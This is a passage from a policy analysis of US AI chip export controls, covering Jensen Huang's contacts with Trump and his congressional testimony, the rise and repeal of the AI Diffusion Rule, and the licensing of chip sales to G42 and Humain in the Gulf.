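Coincidence is a poor explanation for the timing of the July and December decisions, but the timing doesn't show that Huang changed Trump's mind. As a rough calculation, suppose that Huang had eight substantial contacts a year with the president, scattered at random. The chance that a given decision would fall within five days after one of them is about 11% (8 × 5 ÷ 365), and the chance that both decisions would do so is about 1%. But executives ask for meetings when a decision is close, and a president who has more or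 less decided to help a company may well invite its chief executive in. Reporters also have more reason to write about a meeting when a favourable decision follows it, so meetings that led to nothing may be missing from the public record.

Observers generally think the relationship between Trump and Huang improved over time. *The Trump-Jensen speakerphone diplomacy* (Chen, 2026) describes it as moving from friction over policy to strategic alignment. That fits the difference between April and December 2025, but it does not show how much of the movement came from Huang's persuasion and how much from Trump's own plans for trade and manufacturing.

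### The lobby for tighter controls

Nvidia faced organised opposition throughout. In February 2025 the senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, jointly called for controls on the H20 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that rivalled leading American ones. The licence requirement they wanted came in April. Anyone who treats the July decision as evidence of Huang's influence because it followed his meeting should also treat the April decision as evidence of the senators' influence.

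After the July reversal, 20 former officials and national security specialists wrote to Lutnick asking him to restore the ban. They included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They warned that the H20 was well suited to running AI models and that China's military would benefit. The administration did not restore the ban, so service under Trump gave the signatories no obvious advantage over Nvidia.

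Several research institutes made similar arguments, including the Institute for Progress and the Center for a New American Security. Supporters of chip sales have questioned how independent such groups are. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has funded both institutes, and its main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. These ties give readers a reason to check the institutes' work with some care, but they don't make the institutes' estimates of chip performance wrong.

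Anthropic has been the most outspoken AI company on export controls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a newspaper article with Pottinger in January 2025 urging Trump to keep and strengthen them. Nvidia dismissed some of Anthropic's claims about smuggling as "tall tales". Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and needs huge numbers of chips, so it would gain commercially if fewer went to China. But Amodei kept up his criticism after Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and in January 2026 he compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Publicly attacking a major investor and supplier puts Anthropic's business at risk, which makes it more likely that he believes what he says.

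Amazon and Microsoft had a commercial interest in the bill they supported, because both compete with Chinese companies for Nvidia's chips and sell cloud computing to customers who might otherwise rent from those companies. Warren also raised the competition for chips in December 2025, when she said she wanted Huang to explain in public why Nvidia would favour Chinese manufacturers over American companies that needed its best chips.

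Both camps therefore included businesses that stood to gain from the policy their camp recommended, and each camp presented its own policy as a matter of national security. The critics mostly tried to reach the president through letters, articles and Congress, while Huang could speak to him one-on-one.

### What Huang said under oath

The best evidence on those conversations comes from Huang. The leaders of two House committees questioned him under oath for nearly 12 hours on 1 December 2026, when Congress was already investigating Nvidia's exports.

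Huang named Trump and Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration. According to his account, as reported by Mollman, he had spoken to Trump "a handful of times" over a year, usually by telephone, before the Megaspeed affair became public that October. He rarely texted the president and never emailed him. Other Nvidia employees generally attended his in-person meetings, but he would leave wherever he was to take Trump's calls alone. "Whenever he calls I'm at his service," he said. He met Lutnick about as often.

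These habits left few records. Huang testified that he routinely deleted his messages and had changed the settings on some of them. When investigators asked whether he had deleted messages exchanged with Trump or Lutnick, he said he did not recall. Many people delete messages, and he may not have been thinking of investigators when he deleted his. But the two men's memories may now be the only evidence of what they said to each other on the phone.

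Huang's answers to lawmakers were of limited help. He said "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). He may really not have known some of the things he was asked, such as details about Alice Huang's husband. Other answers are harder to accept. He said he could not recall whether he held an active security clearance. Asked whether he was unaware that China's Ministry of State Security had an interest in Nvidia's technology, he answered "Not that I recall, sir", according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). The Republican chairmen accused him of "willful blindness". The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026)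 also described him as largely evasive, but said his answers showed a close relationship with the White House.

The White House had contacted Huang's lawyers beforehand. Its deputy counsel, Sean Hayes, confirmed in an email that Trump did not plan to assert executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential. Hayes also wrote that Huang should speak only with "thoughtful consideration of the impact public disclosure could have" on foreign policy or national security. Cameron reported that Huang's lawyer, Joshua Levy, told the committees that this was guidance and that nobody had given instructions to withhold information. A Justice Department spokesperson also denied telling Huang to hold back about his conversations with officials, according to Edwards (2026), in *Trump leaves Nvidia CEO twisting in legal jeopardy with sudden rug pull*.

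A witness whose company needs export licences would probably take such an email seriously, even a polite one. The email may have made him more cautious, but he also had strong reasons to say little, because his company and his private life were under investigation. Huang also acknowledged speaking to Trump between the committees' request and the interview, though he said they had not discussed his testimony.

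Some of what he did say was against his interest, which makes it more believable. He called the chance to compete in China "a big gift for us" and described negotiating directly with the president over the government's share of H200 sales, which Trump first set at 50% and finally at 25%. He flatly denied that Chinese interests had worked through him, saying that neither Chinese officials nor Alice Huang had asked him to lobby Trump for H200 or Blackwell sales.

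### Where Nvidia's influence is documented

Timothy Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, gave more specific testimony the next day. According to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026), he said Huang had driven the push to sell the H200 in China. He also said a senior Commerce Department official had asked him to help work out the terms on which Chinese companies could buy advanced chips. Teter sent a draft to prospective buyers and included their changes in a proposal for Washington.

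The committee chairmen described Nvidia's consultation with its Chinese buyers as "helping Chinese companies like Alibaba negotiate the security conditions for H200 chips", in a statement quoted in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026). A more charitable explanation is that BIS had long consulted industry on how to write workable rules, and that conditions no buyer will accept amount to a refusal. But security conditions exist because the government doesn't fully trust the buyer, and Nvidia collected the buyers' edits before officials received the proposal. Teter also knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China on where the H200s it had shipped ended up.

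This is much better evidence of influence than the dates of Huang's meetings, because it identifies a request, a draft and a way for a private company's wording to enter a government decision. The evidence would be stronger if readers could compare the draft with the final conditions and see how much of Nvidia's text officials kept. It also concerns the terms of the sales, which officials had already begun to consider allowing. Huang had the opportunity to persuade Trump to allow the sales at all, and he probably made some difference in July and December 2025, but no published document or testimony shows that Trump would have refused without him.

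## The AI Diffusion Rule and why it was dropped

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended its chip controls from China and several dozen other countries to the whole world. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, so it was left to the Trump administration to decide whether to apply the rule. BIS wanted to close two gaps in the earlier controls. Chinese companies could get chips through countries that American exporters supplied without a licence, and BIS had no control over finished models. Anyone who copies a model's weights (its parameters) can run the model without paying to train it.

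### Three groups of countries

BIS (2025) required a licence to send an upper-tier AI chip anywhere in the world. Buyers in 18 allied countries did not need one if their companies were also headquartered in the United States or one of those allies. The 18 were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo, along with Macau, still faced a presumption of denial. All other countries fell into a middle group, which included NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, as well as Switzerland, Israel, India, Singapore and the Gulf states.

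For each middle-group country, BIS would have presumed approval until the chips it had licensed there since the start of 2025 reached 790 million TPP, and then refused further applications. The quota was fixed until the end of 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the quota equaled about 49,900 H100s, or about 22,000 of Nvidia's later, faster B200s. A government could double its quota by giving Washington assurances, but BIS had listed no such government when it published the rule.

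BIS did not count small orders or chips for approved data-centre operators towards a country's quota, so the quota did not cap the country's total computing power. A "national" operator needed a separate approval for each country, while a "universal" operator, which had to be based in the United States or an exempt ally, could build in many countries with one approval.

| Route into a middle-group country | Limit | Equivalent in H100s |
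|---|---|---:|
| Small orders, no licence needed | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country to 2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, with government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP per country | 100,000 |
| National operator | 633 million TPP per company and country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000 rising to 320,000 |
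| Universal operator | 7% of the company's own AI computing power in any one country, 25% in the whole group | Depends on the company |

A single approved national operator could therefore have acquired more than six times its country's ordinary quota. A universal operator that owned a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 of them in any one middle-group country and up to 250,000 across the group.

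### Guarded buildings and guarded models

To win approval, operators had to run their data centres roughly to the standard that US agencies demand of cloud companies holding their most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. BIS banned windows in server rooms and wanted either guards patrolling around the clock or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Operators had to vet staff, track chips in transit and report twice a year how many chips they had and where. They could not depend on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips or networking equipment. National operators also had to name their customers and explain how they would prove that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested proving this by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

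The controls on models were new to American export law. They applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). BIS exempted models with published weights and any closed model less capable than the best published one. Restricting a model makes little sense when anyone can download a better one, but the second exemption meant the control would cover less whenever open models improved.

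Companies based in the United States or an exempt ally could keep controlled weights in a middle-group country if the building met the security standard. Companies based elsewhere needed a licence, which BIS would presumptively deny. Operators had to store the weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to narrow, reviewed uses such as answering queries. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, roughly the speed of an early home broadband line.

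The country quota would have left middle-group countries enough chips to train models of this size. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If 50,000 of them sustained 40% of that speed, they would reach 10^26 operations in about two months. BIS restricted training separately, by forbidding approved operators to train controlled models outside the United States and the exempt allies without its permission.

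### Safety, diversion and keeping data centres at home

BIS had hardly mentioned AI safety in its chip rules of 2022 and 2023. In the preamble to its new rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS warned that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and it cited a Homeland Security finding that the danger came from "both state and non-state actors". This concern applied to anyone who might misuse a powerful model, including people with no link to China.

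The limits on training are the best evidence that this concern shaped the rule. They would have required even Microsoft to get permission to train its largest closed models in Switzerland. Fear of Chinese theft cannot fully explain this, because Microsoft could have stored the same weights in a secure building there. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries, which would suit someone who wanted a few governments to oversee that training.

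In the diffusion rule, BIS restricted who could hold the most capable models but did not require anyone to test models for dangerous abilities or report accidents. It left developers' conduct to other policies, chiefly Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order on his first day in office, four months before exporters were due to comply with the diffusion rule. The revocation considerably weakened the case for concentrating frontier AI in a few well-governed countries, because the United States had dropped its main rules for governing it.

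Fear of diversion to China explains most of the duties on chips: the counts, the customer lists, the tracking in transit and the proof of location. It also explains the country quotas fairly well, since limiting the chips a country receives limits how many its middlemen can pass on. It doesn't explain why American universal operators had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States. Moving chips from Ohio to Norway, an exempt ally, would have done little to help China. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the reason for this limit, calling it essential "that we do not offshore this critical technology".

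The rule had a commercial side from the start. Reuters reporters Alper and Nellis later wrote that it was meant to route most foreign purchases through a handful of American cloud companies. Those companies stood to gain customers in the middle group of countries, while chipmakers and local data-centre firms stood to lose sales.

### The campaign against the rule

Nvidia criticized the rule the day it came out. Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, said the outgoing administration had drafted it in secret and would weaken American competitiveness without reducing any threat. He also praised the first Trump administration's approach to AI, a week before the second began. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, complained that officials had rushed out a major change without consulting industry. BIS answered that the four-month delay before companies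 had to comply would give them time to study the rule and comment. The complaint still had some merit, because officials can more easily ignore comments on a rule they have already issued.

Oracle, which had announced a $6.5 billion cloud investment in Malaysia, made the most dramatic prediction. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president, wrote in early January that the rule would shrink the global market for American chip companies by 80% and hand it to their Chinese rivals. That figure is hard to believe because BIS barely restricted sales within the United States and to the 18 allies, and American cloud companies were Nvidia's biggest customers.

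Microsoft's objection was narrower, which made it more persuasive. In January its president, Brad Smith, said the company could meet the security standards. In late February he urged the new administration to keep those standards and drop the numerical limits on the middle group of countries. He argued that countries unsure of getting American chips would turn to China, as many had done for mobile networks.

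Defenders of the rule, among them Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, replied that China could not make enough good AI chips to supply these countries. Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump administration official in charge of BIS, partly supported this in June 2025, when he told a House committee that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to buyers in China. That equals the ordinary quotas of four middle-group countries in number, but Huawei's chips were weaker than the H100. Smith's argument, however, was about a longer period. A government that feels shut out may choose a Chinese supplier years later, when more chips are available, and Huawei's output in 2025 is little guide to whether that will happen.

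Foreign governments objected mostly to how the rule ranked them. BIS had exempted ten EU members and put the other 17 in the middle group, although the EU is a single market. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, responded that selling chips to Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, which hosts thousands of American troops, also protested. The rule's supporters could point out that few of these countries were likely to need more than the limit of 50,000 H100s outside approved data centres by 2027, and that assurances would double that limit. This was a fair answer about supply, but it did little to address governments' objections to being trusted less than their neighbours.

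In its April 2025 comments to BIS, Anthropic backed the framework but asked officials to reduce the number of chips that middle-group buyers could get without a licence, because smugglers could exploit the exception. At 1,700 H100s per buyer, 30 front companies with no visible common owner could have collected as many chips in a year as a country's whole quota.

### The announcement of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Kessler told BIS's enforcement staff not to enforce it. The department promised a replacement but gave no timetable or description of its contents, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding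 AI Diffusion Rule*. The same week, the administration announced agreements for large chip sales to the Gulf states, all of which were in the rule's middle group.

BIS issued three guidance documents alongside the announcement, listed in Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). One warned exporters and cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would use their chips to train an AI model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Another listed warning signs of diversion and the checks a seller should make, such as whether a new customer's data centre had enough power for the chips it had ordered.

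In the remaining document, BIS said that China's Huawei Ascend chips had probably been designed or made in breach of US export controls, so anyone using them without permission risked a violation. Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* reported that BIS, in the first version of its press release, told companies that using the chips would break US rules. Within days BIS replaced that version with a milder warning about the risks.

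These documents suggest that officials were not simply trying to free the chip companies from regulation. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* concluded that sellers had to do more checks even as more countries opened to them. The Huawei warning is harder to interpret. It fits the dependence argument because it pushed foreign developers towards American hardware, but it also discouraged customers from buying from Nvidia's main Chinese rival.

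### A rule on the books for 18 months

The announcement did not repeal the diffusion rule. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, whether Commerce should have submitted the announcement to Congress as a rule. GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026) that it should have, because a blanket order not to enforce a regulation changes companies' rights and duties even if the text stays the same. Commerce had admitted that the diffusion rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished a new rulemaking, and GAO knew of no steps it had taken towards one.

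The regulation was still legally in force, but exporters had a promise that nobody would apply it. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. The administration left this situation in place for a year and a half, although it had complained about regulatory burden.

BIS formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, as part of the new rule on remote access that also brought back licences for some countries. BIS had promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule, but it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule that carried out the repeal (BIS, 2026). Gayed's investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), lists the deletions, including the country quotas, the exemption for allies, the small-order exception, the system of approved data-centre operators and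 the controls on model weights. Gayed calls this a repeal of the entire rule, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept two parts. One lets companies ship chips without a licence for manufacturing and storage. The other extends American jurisdiction to foreign-made AI chips sent anywhere in the world.

Officials could therefore have kept some parts of the rule and dropped others. In 2025 the government's regulatory agenda, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), listed a plan to rescind "portions" of the rule. Microsoft, one of the main objectors, had asked officials to keep the security standards. Officials kept none of the provisions that rested on the safety rationale.

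### The replacement that tied chips to investment

Commerce sent a draft replacement to other agencies in late February 2026. Alper and Nellis saw a document describing it, and reported on 5 March that the conditions would rise with the number of chips:

| Size of purchase or installation | Condition under discussion |
|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | A licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer ran software that stopped them being linked into a cluster |
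| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possible visits by US export control officials |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in US AI data centres, or security guarantees |

Close allies would have lost their exemption. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), companies would have needed US permission for virtually all AI chip exports. The document that Alper and Nellis saw did not mention model weights.

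Some of these conditions address security. Chips that cannot form a cluster are of little use for training a large model, and inspectors can find out whether a shipment has disappeared. Requiring investment in American data centres serves neither purpose, which points to a bargaining motive. Saif Khan, a security official under Biden, told Reuters that the rule could help against diversion, but that its global reach raised concerns that the administration wanted leverage over allies. Commerce did little to dispel those concerns when it said it was discussing how to formalise the approach of its Gulf agreements, in which Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had agreed to invest in the United States.

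Biden's officials had also used foreign demand for chips to keep data centres in the United States, by capping how much American companies could build abroad. Under the 2026 draft, officials would have pursued the same aim by asking foreigners to help pay for building US data centres.

Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March. An official told Freifeld of Reuters that all the discussions had been preliminary. A former official thought the withdrawal reflected disagreement within the administration about how to combine AI supremacy with national security. Three days after the withdrawal, according to Fudan University, the department launched its programme to promote American AI exports. No general replacement for the diffusion rule had appeared by early December 2026.

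### Why the administration dropped it

Good evidence supports the commercial explanation. Nvidia, Oracle and the industry association all wanted the rule gone, and the order not to enforce it came just before they would have had to comply. Commerce also told GAO that not enforcing the rule would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". GAO used this statement against the department, which was arguing that its announcement did not substantially affect outsiders. Because the admission hurt the department's case, it is good evidence that officials valued the relief to business, but it does not show that they would have kept the rule otherwise.

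However, helping chipmakers was not the government's only aim. It restricted Nvidia's H20 a month before it dropped the rule, and in 2026 it drafted a licensing system that covered even more of the chipmakers' customers.

The rule's design gave officials real reasons to object. BIS allotted India, with 1.4 billion people, the same quota as Iceland, with about 400,000, a uniform allocation that ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* singled out for comment. BIS, already short of staff, would also have had to track every country's running total, audit data centres abroad and judge which closed models were better than the best open one. But officials could have fixed the quotas by raising or removing them, as Microsoft proposed, so the design flaws better explain why they wanted changes than why they abandoned the whole framework.

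Damage to diplomatic relations was probably a real concern in May 2025, when dozens of governments had a grievance and the president was about to visit three of them in the Gulf. That concern does not seem to have influenced policy for long. Less than a year later, the same department was considering licence requirements for chip exports to Britain and Japan, which Biden's rule had exempted.

The Trump administration's hostility to Biden's policies made the rule easier to drop. Biden's officials had issued it in their last week in office, and few companies had yet built their plans around it. Commerce was still calling it "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" in March 2026. Yet Trump kept the chip export limits Biden imposed in 2022 and 2023, so coming from Biden was not enough to get a policy dropped.

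The explanation that best fits both the withdrawal and the draft is that the administration wanted to negotiate chip access country by country. With published quotas, a government knew roughly what it would get and which security commitments would double it, so the president had little to bargain with. Observers noticed this possibility at the time. Engadget reported in May 2025 that a replacement might become part of the tariff negotiations, and Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed direct deals between governments among the likely options. However, the clearest evidence of a bargaining motive, the investment condition, dates from ten months after the decision, so officials may have recognized the leverage only after using it in the Gulf.

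## The Gulf chip deals

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia want to become centres of AI computing. They have money, land and cheap energy, but they depend on foreign suppliers for AI chips. American companies could sell them chips freely until 2023, when BIS extended its licence requirement to countries on several existing watch lists, including one for missile technology that named both states. BIS promised to approve most sales there, but the Biden administration hesitated over large direct sales to state-backed AI companies.

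### G42 and its Chinese suppliers

Much of that hesitation concerned G42, an AI and cloud company in Abu Dhabi. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser, the head of its sovereign wealth fund and a brother of its president.

According to *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan staff report by Senate Banking Democrats, G42 had built its infrastructure with Chinese partners, including Huawei, and US officials had considered putting it on a trade blacklist. The report's claims are worth checking against its sources. For example, it says G42 provided American technology that helped China improve its missiles, but the headline of the Financial Times article it cites refers to "UAE technology".

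In 2024 Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 (Varma, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*). To get American technology, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems and give up its Chinese investments. This suggests that access to American chips can change what a foreign company buys. However, Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, took over G42's China fund, so the holdings stayed in Abu Dhabi.

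### What the governments announced in May 2025

President Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the UAE in the same week that Commerce dropped the country quotas. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The Senate Democrats, citing Reuters, said the preliminary terms would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year. G42 would receive 20%, or 100,000, and the rest would go to American companies operating in the country.

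These figures are consistent. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a five-gigawatt campus could run 2.5 million chips, or five years of the full allowance. Counted in Nvidia B200s, G42's annual share alone would have been more than four times a country's ordinary three-year quota under the AI Diffusion Rule.

In return, the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It had already announced $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States that March, and Tahnoon had told Trump in person. Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion. Both totals cover many industries and several years, and include investments that the two countries might have made anyway.

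The Saudi chip sales centred on Humain, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched that week. Nvidia said it would start by supplying 18,000 of its Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. AMD, Amazon and Qualcomm also announced agreements with Humain.

### From announcements to licences

The exporters still needed licences, which took months. In June, Reuters described the UAE campus agreement as "far from finalised". According to press accounts over the summer and autumn, the delay arose because some officials feared that chips would reach China and because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the Emirati investments settled before BIS released the chips.

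BIS licensed American operators first. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported in October that BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American customers in the UAE, including Oracle. On 19 November, while the Saudi crown prince was in Washington, Commerce approved direct sales to the Gulf companies G42 and Humain. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

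| Buyer | Chips announced | Chips licensed in October and November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 100,000 a year | Up to 35,000 |
| American companies in the UAE | 400,000 a year | Several billion dollars' worth |
| Humain | About 600,000 from Nvidia alone | Up to 35,000 |

The approval covered about four months of G42's planned allowance and about 6% of the Nvidia chips in Humain's plans. Those plans, listed in Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*, also included a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI as its first customer. Newsio's *U.S. greenlights AI chip exports to Gulf tech giants* (2025) valued 35,000 chips at about $1 billion. At that price, the October licences for American companies covered perhaps 100,000 chips, or fewer if their total value included complete servers.

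G42 (2025) called the November approval a move "from planning to deployment", but its main project, a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI called Stargate UAE, was still under construction. More than a year later, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the campus's first two buildings were complete, with a capacity of 200 megawatts. That is 4% of the campus's planned capacity and enough to run at most about 100,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each. The number installed could be much lower.

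Lutnick's demand, like the investment condition in the 2026 draft rule, points to a bargaining motive, but it could also serve security. If the UAE pays for a gigawatt of American data centres for each gigawatt it builds at home, the United States can keep its lead in computing power while exporting chips. Officials could have wanted both that lead and the money.

The size of the November approvals also suggests that diplomacy mattered. G42 and Humain each received approval for 35,000 chips, although G42 had a long record of Chinese partnerships and Humain was six months old, with hardly any record. Separate risk assessments would be unlikely to produce the same number for both. Officials more likely wanted to treat two friendly governments equally, though they may also have chosen a modest first batch for each to test the safeguards.

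### The war with Iran and the July 2026 rule

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The next morning, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026), and Kahn (2026) described outages that affected banking and payments. On 31 March, Iranian state media threatened a dozen American technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*.

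These were ordinary cloud facilities, but a five-gigawatt campus within range of the same drones would be a more valuable target. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argued that Iran had tried to make investors hesitate and had failed. Construction at the UAE campus supports his view so far. Nvidia's Ruth Berry said in October that the company's plans for the region "have not changed" (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*), though Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to say so. By November the Gulf's plans faced a different risk because they relied heavily on Nvidia, which was in turmoil, as Hancock (2026) noted in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*.

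The war made the UAE more useful to Washington. On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the country off two of its watch lists and into a group of close partners. The rule, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets these buyers in the UAE receive AI chips without a licence:

- government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies
- G42 and its cloud business, Core42
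- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

Other companies in the UAE still need licences, unless BIS adds them to the list. Saudi Arabia got no such treatment under the rule.

In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was unusually open about its reasons. It credited the UAE's support for American operations against Iran, its commitment to preventing diversion, and its reaffirmed promise of matching investments in American AI infrastructure. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* described the rule as a reward for wartime help. Rewarding an ally counts as foreign policy under the Export Control Reform Act. BIS had less to gain legally from mentioning the investments, so its mention of them is better evidence that they mattered.

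The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to keep their status, but the rule does not explain what becoming one would involve. A change of control could help security by putting G42's managers and records within easier reach of American courts. Registering a new parent company in Delaware while Tahnoon stayed in charge would change much less.

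### Security conditions and Chinese access

Commerce made the November 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It also said BIS was "engaging" with the two companies about them and would monitor compliance, according to Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. This wording suggests that officials were still working out some details when they announced the approvals. Because licence terms are confidential, outsiders cannot check how strict they are or whether the companies have met them.

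The July rule weakened this form of control. When BIS issues a licence, it can limit who uses the chips in that shipment and require reports on it. The new rule lets exporters ship to G42 without a licence, so BIS has no licence to which it can attach such terms. The unpublished agreement between the two governments may contain similar duties, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but BIS has less direct leverage over each sale. The rule also gives security officials a smaller part in choosing the buyers. The Secretary of Commerce decides which companies to add to the list after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, have no role under the rule.

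Chinese companies can buy chips in the Gulf through a local subsidiary or use them remotely. Mondaq reported that BIS guidance of May 2026 confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to supply a Chinese-owned company anywhere, including in the UAE. On remote access, Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reported critics' fears that G42's computing power could end up rented to Beijing. The concern is practical because G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants the UAE to export AI services, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

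BIS restricted such rentals in November 2026. Morrison Foerster explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. That is the computing power of about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, less than 1% of the number of chips in G42's November 2025 approval. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If they don't, they risk losing access to future exports.

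The new limit appears to cover G42 as well. Under the July rule, approvals do not override BIS's separate restrictions on how buyers use controlled goods, and BIS put the rental limit among those restrictions. But for the 18 months after the May 2025 agreements, any protection against remote access came mainly from licence terms and private promises. The limit is also too new for there to be any record of how well BIS enforces it.

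### The strategic case and the objections

Supporters see the sales as a way to bind the Gulf to the United States, an approach Soliman (2026) calls "Compute Diplomacy" in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*. A Gulf government that builds around American chips and cloud companies has reason to keep Chinese suppliers out, because Washington can withhold later generations of chips. G42's break with Huawei is the best example. The dependence argument is easier to make for sales to the Gulf than for sales to China, since the aim is to win over a partner rather than influence a rival.

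The Gulf can also contribute capital and energy. American developers often wait years for new power connections, while Gulf governments can approve a site, generate the electricity and finance the building. Under the UAE plan, American companies would operate four-fifths of the chips, so much of the capacity would serve their customers. The Gulf was unlikely to turn to China for chips in 2025 because Huawei produced so few, but such a shift becomes more plausible over the ten or more years a campus might run.

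Critics worry first about diversion. American operators reduce this risk because they keep customer records and are subject to American courts. These safeguards help less with the chips that G42 controls, and operators in the UAE must also obey Emirati law. If the Emirati government demanded access during a crisis, an American company might have to choose between keeping its licence and protecting its local staff.

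Another objection is that the UAE and Saudi Arabia could use AI run on the chips to watch their own populations, even if no Chinese company ever used them. Both countries are monarchies that tolerate little dissent. G42 already gives cause for concern because Peng previously ran a messaging app that American intelligence agencies identified as a tool the Emirati government used to track its users, according to reporting cited by the Senate Democrats. The UAE's armed forces can also now buy AI chips without a licence.

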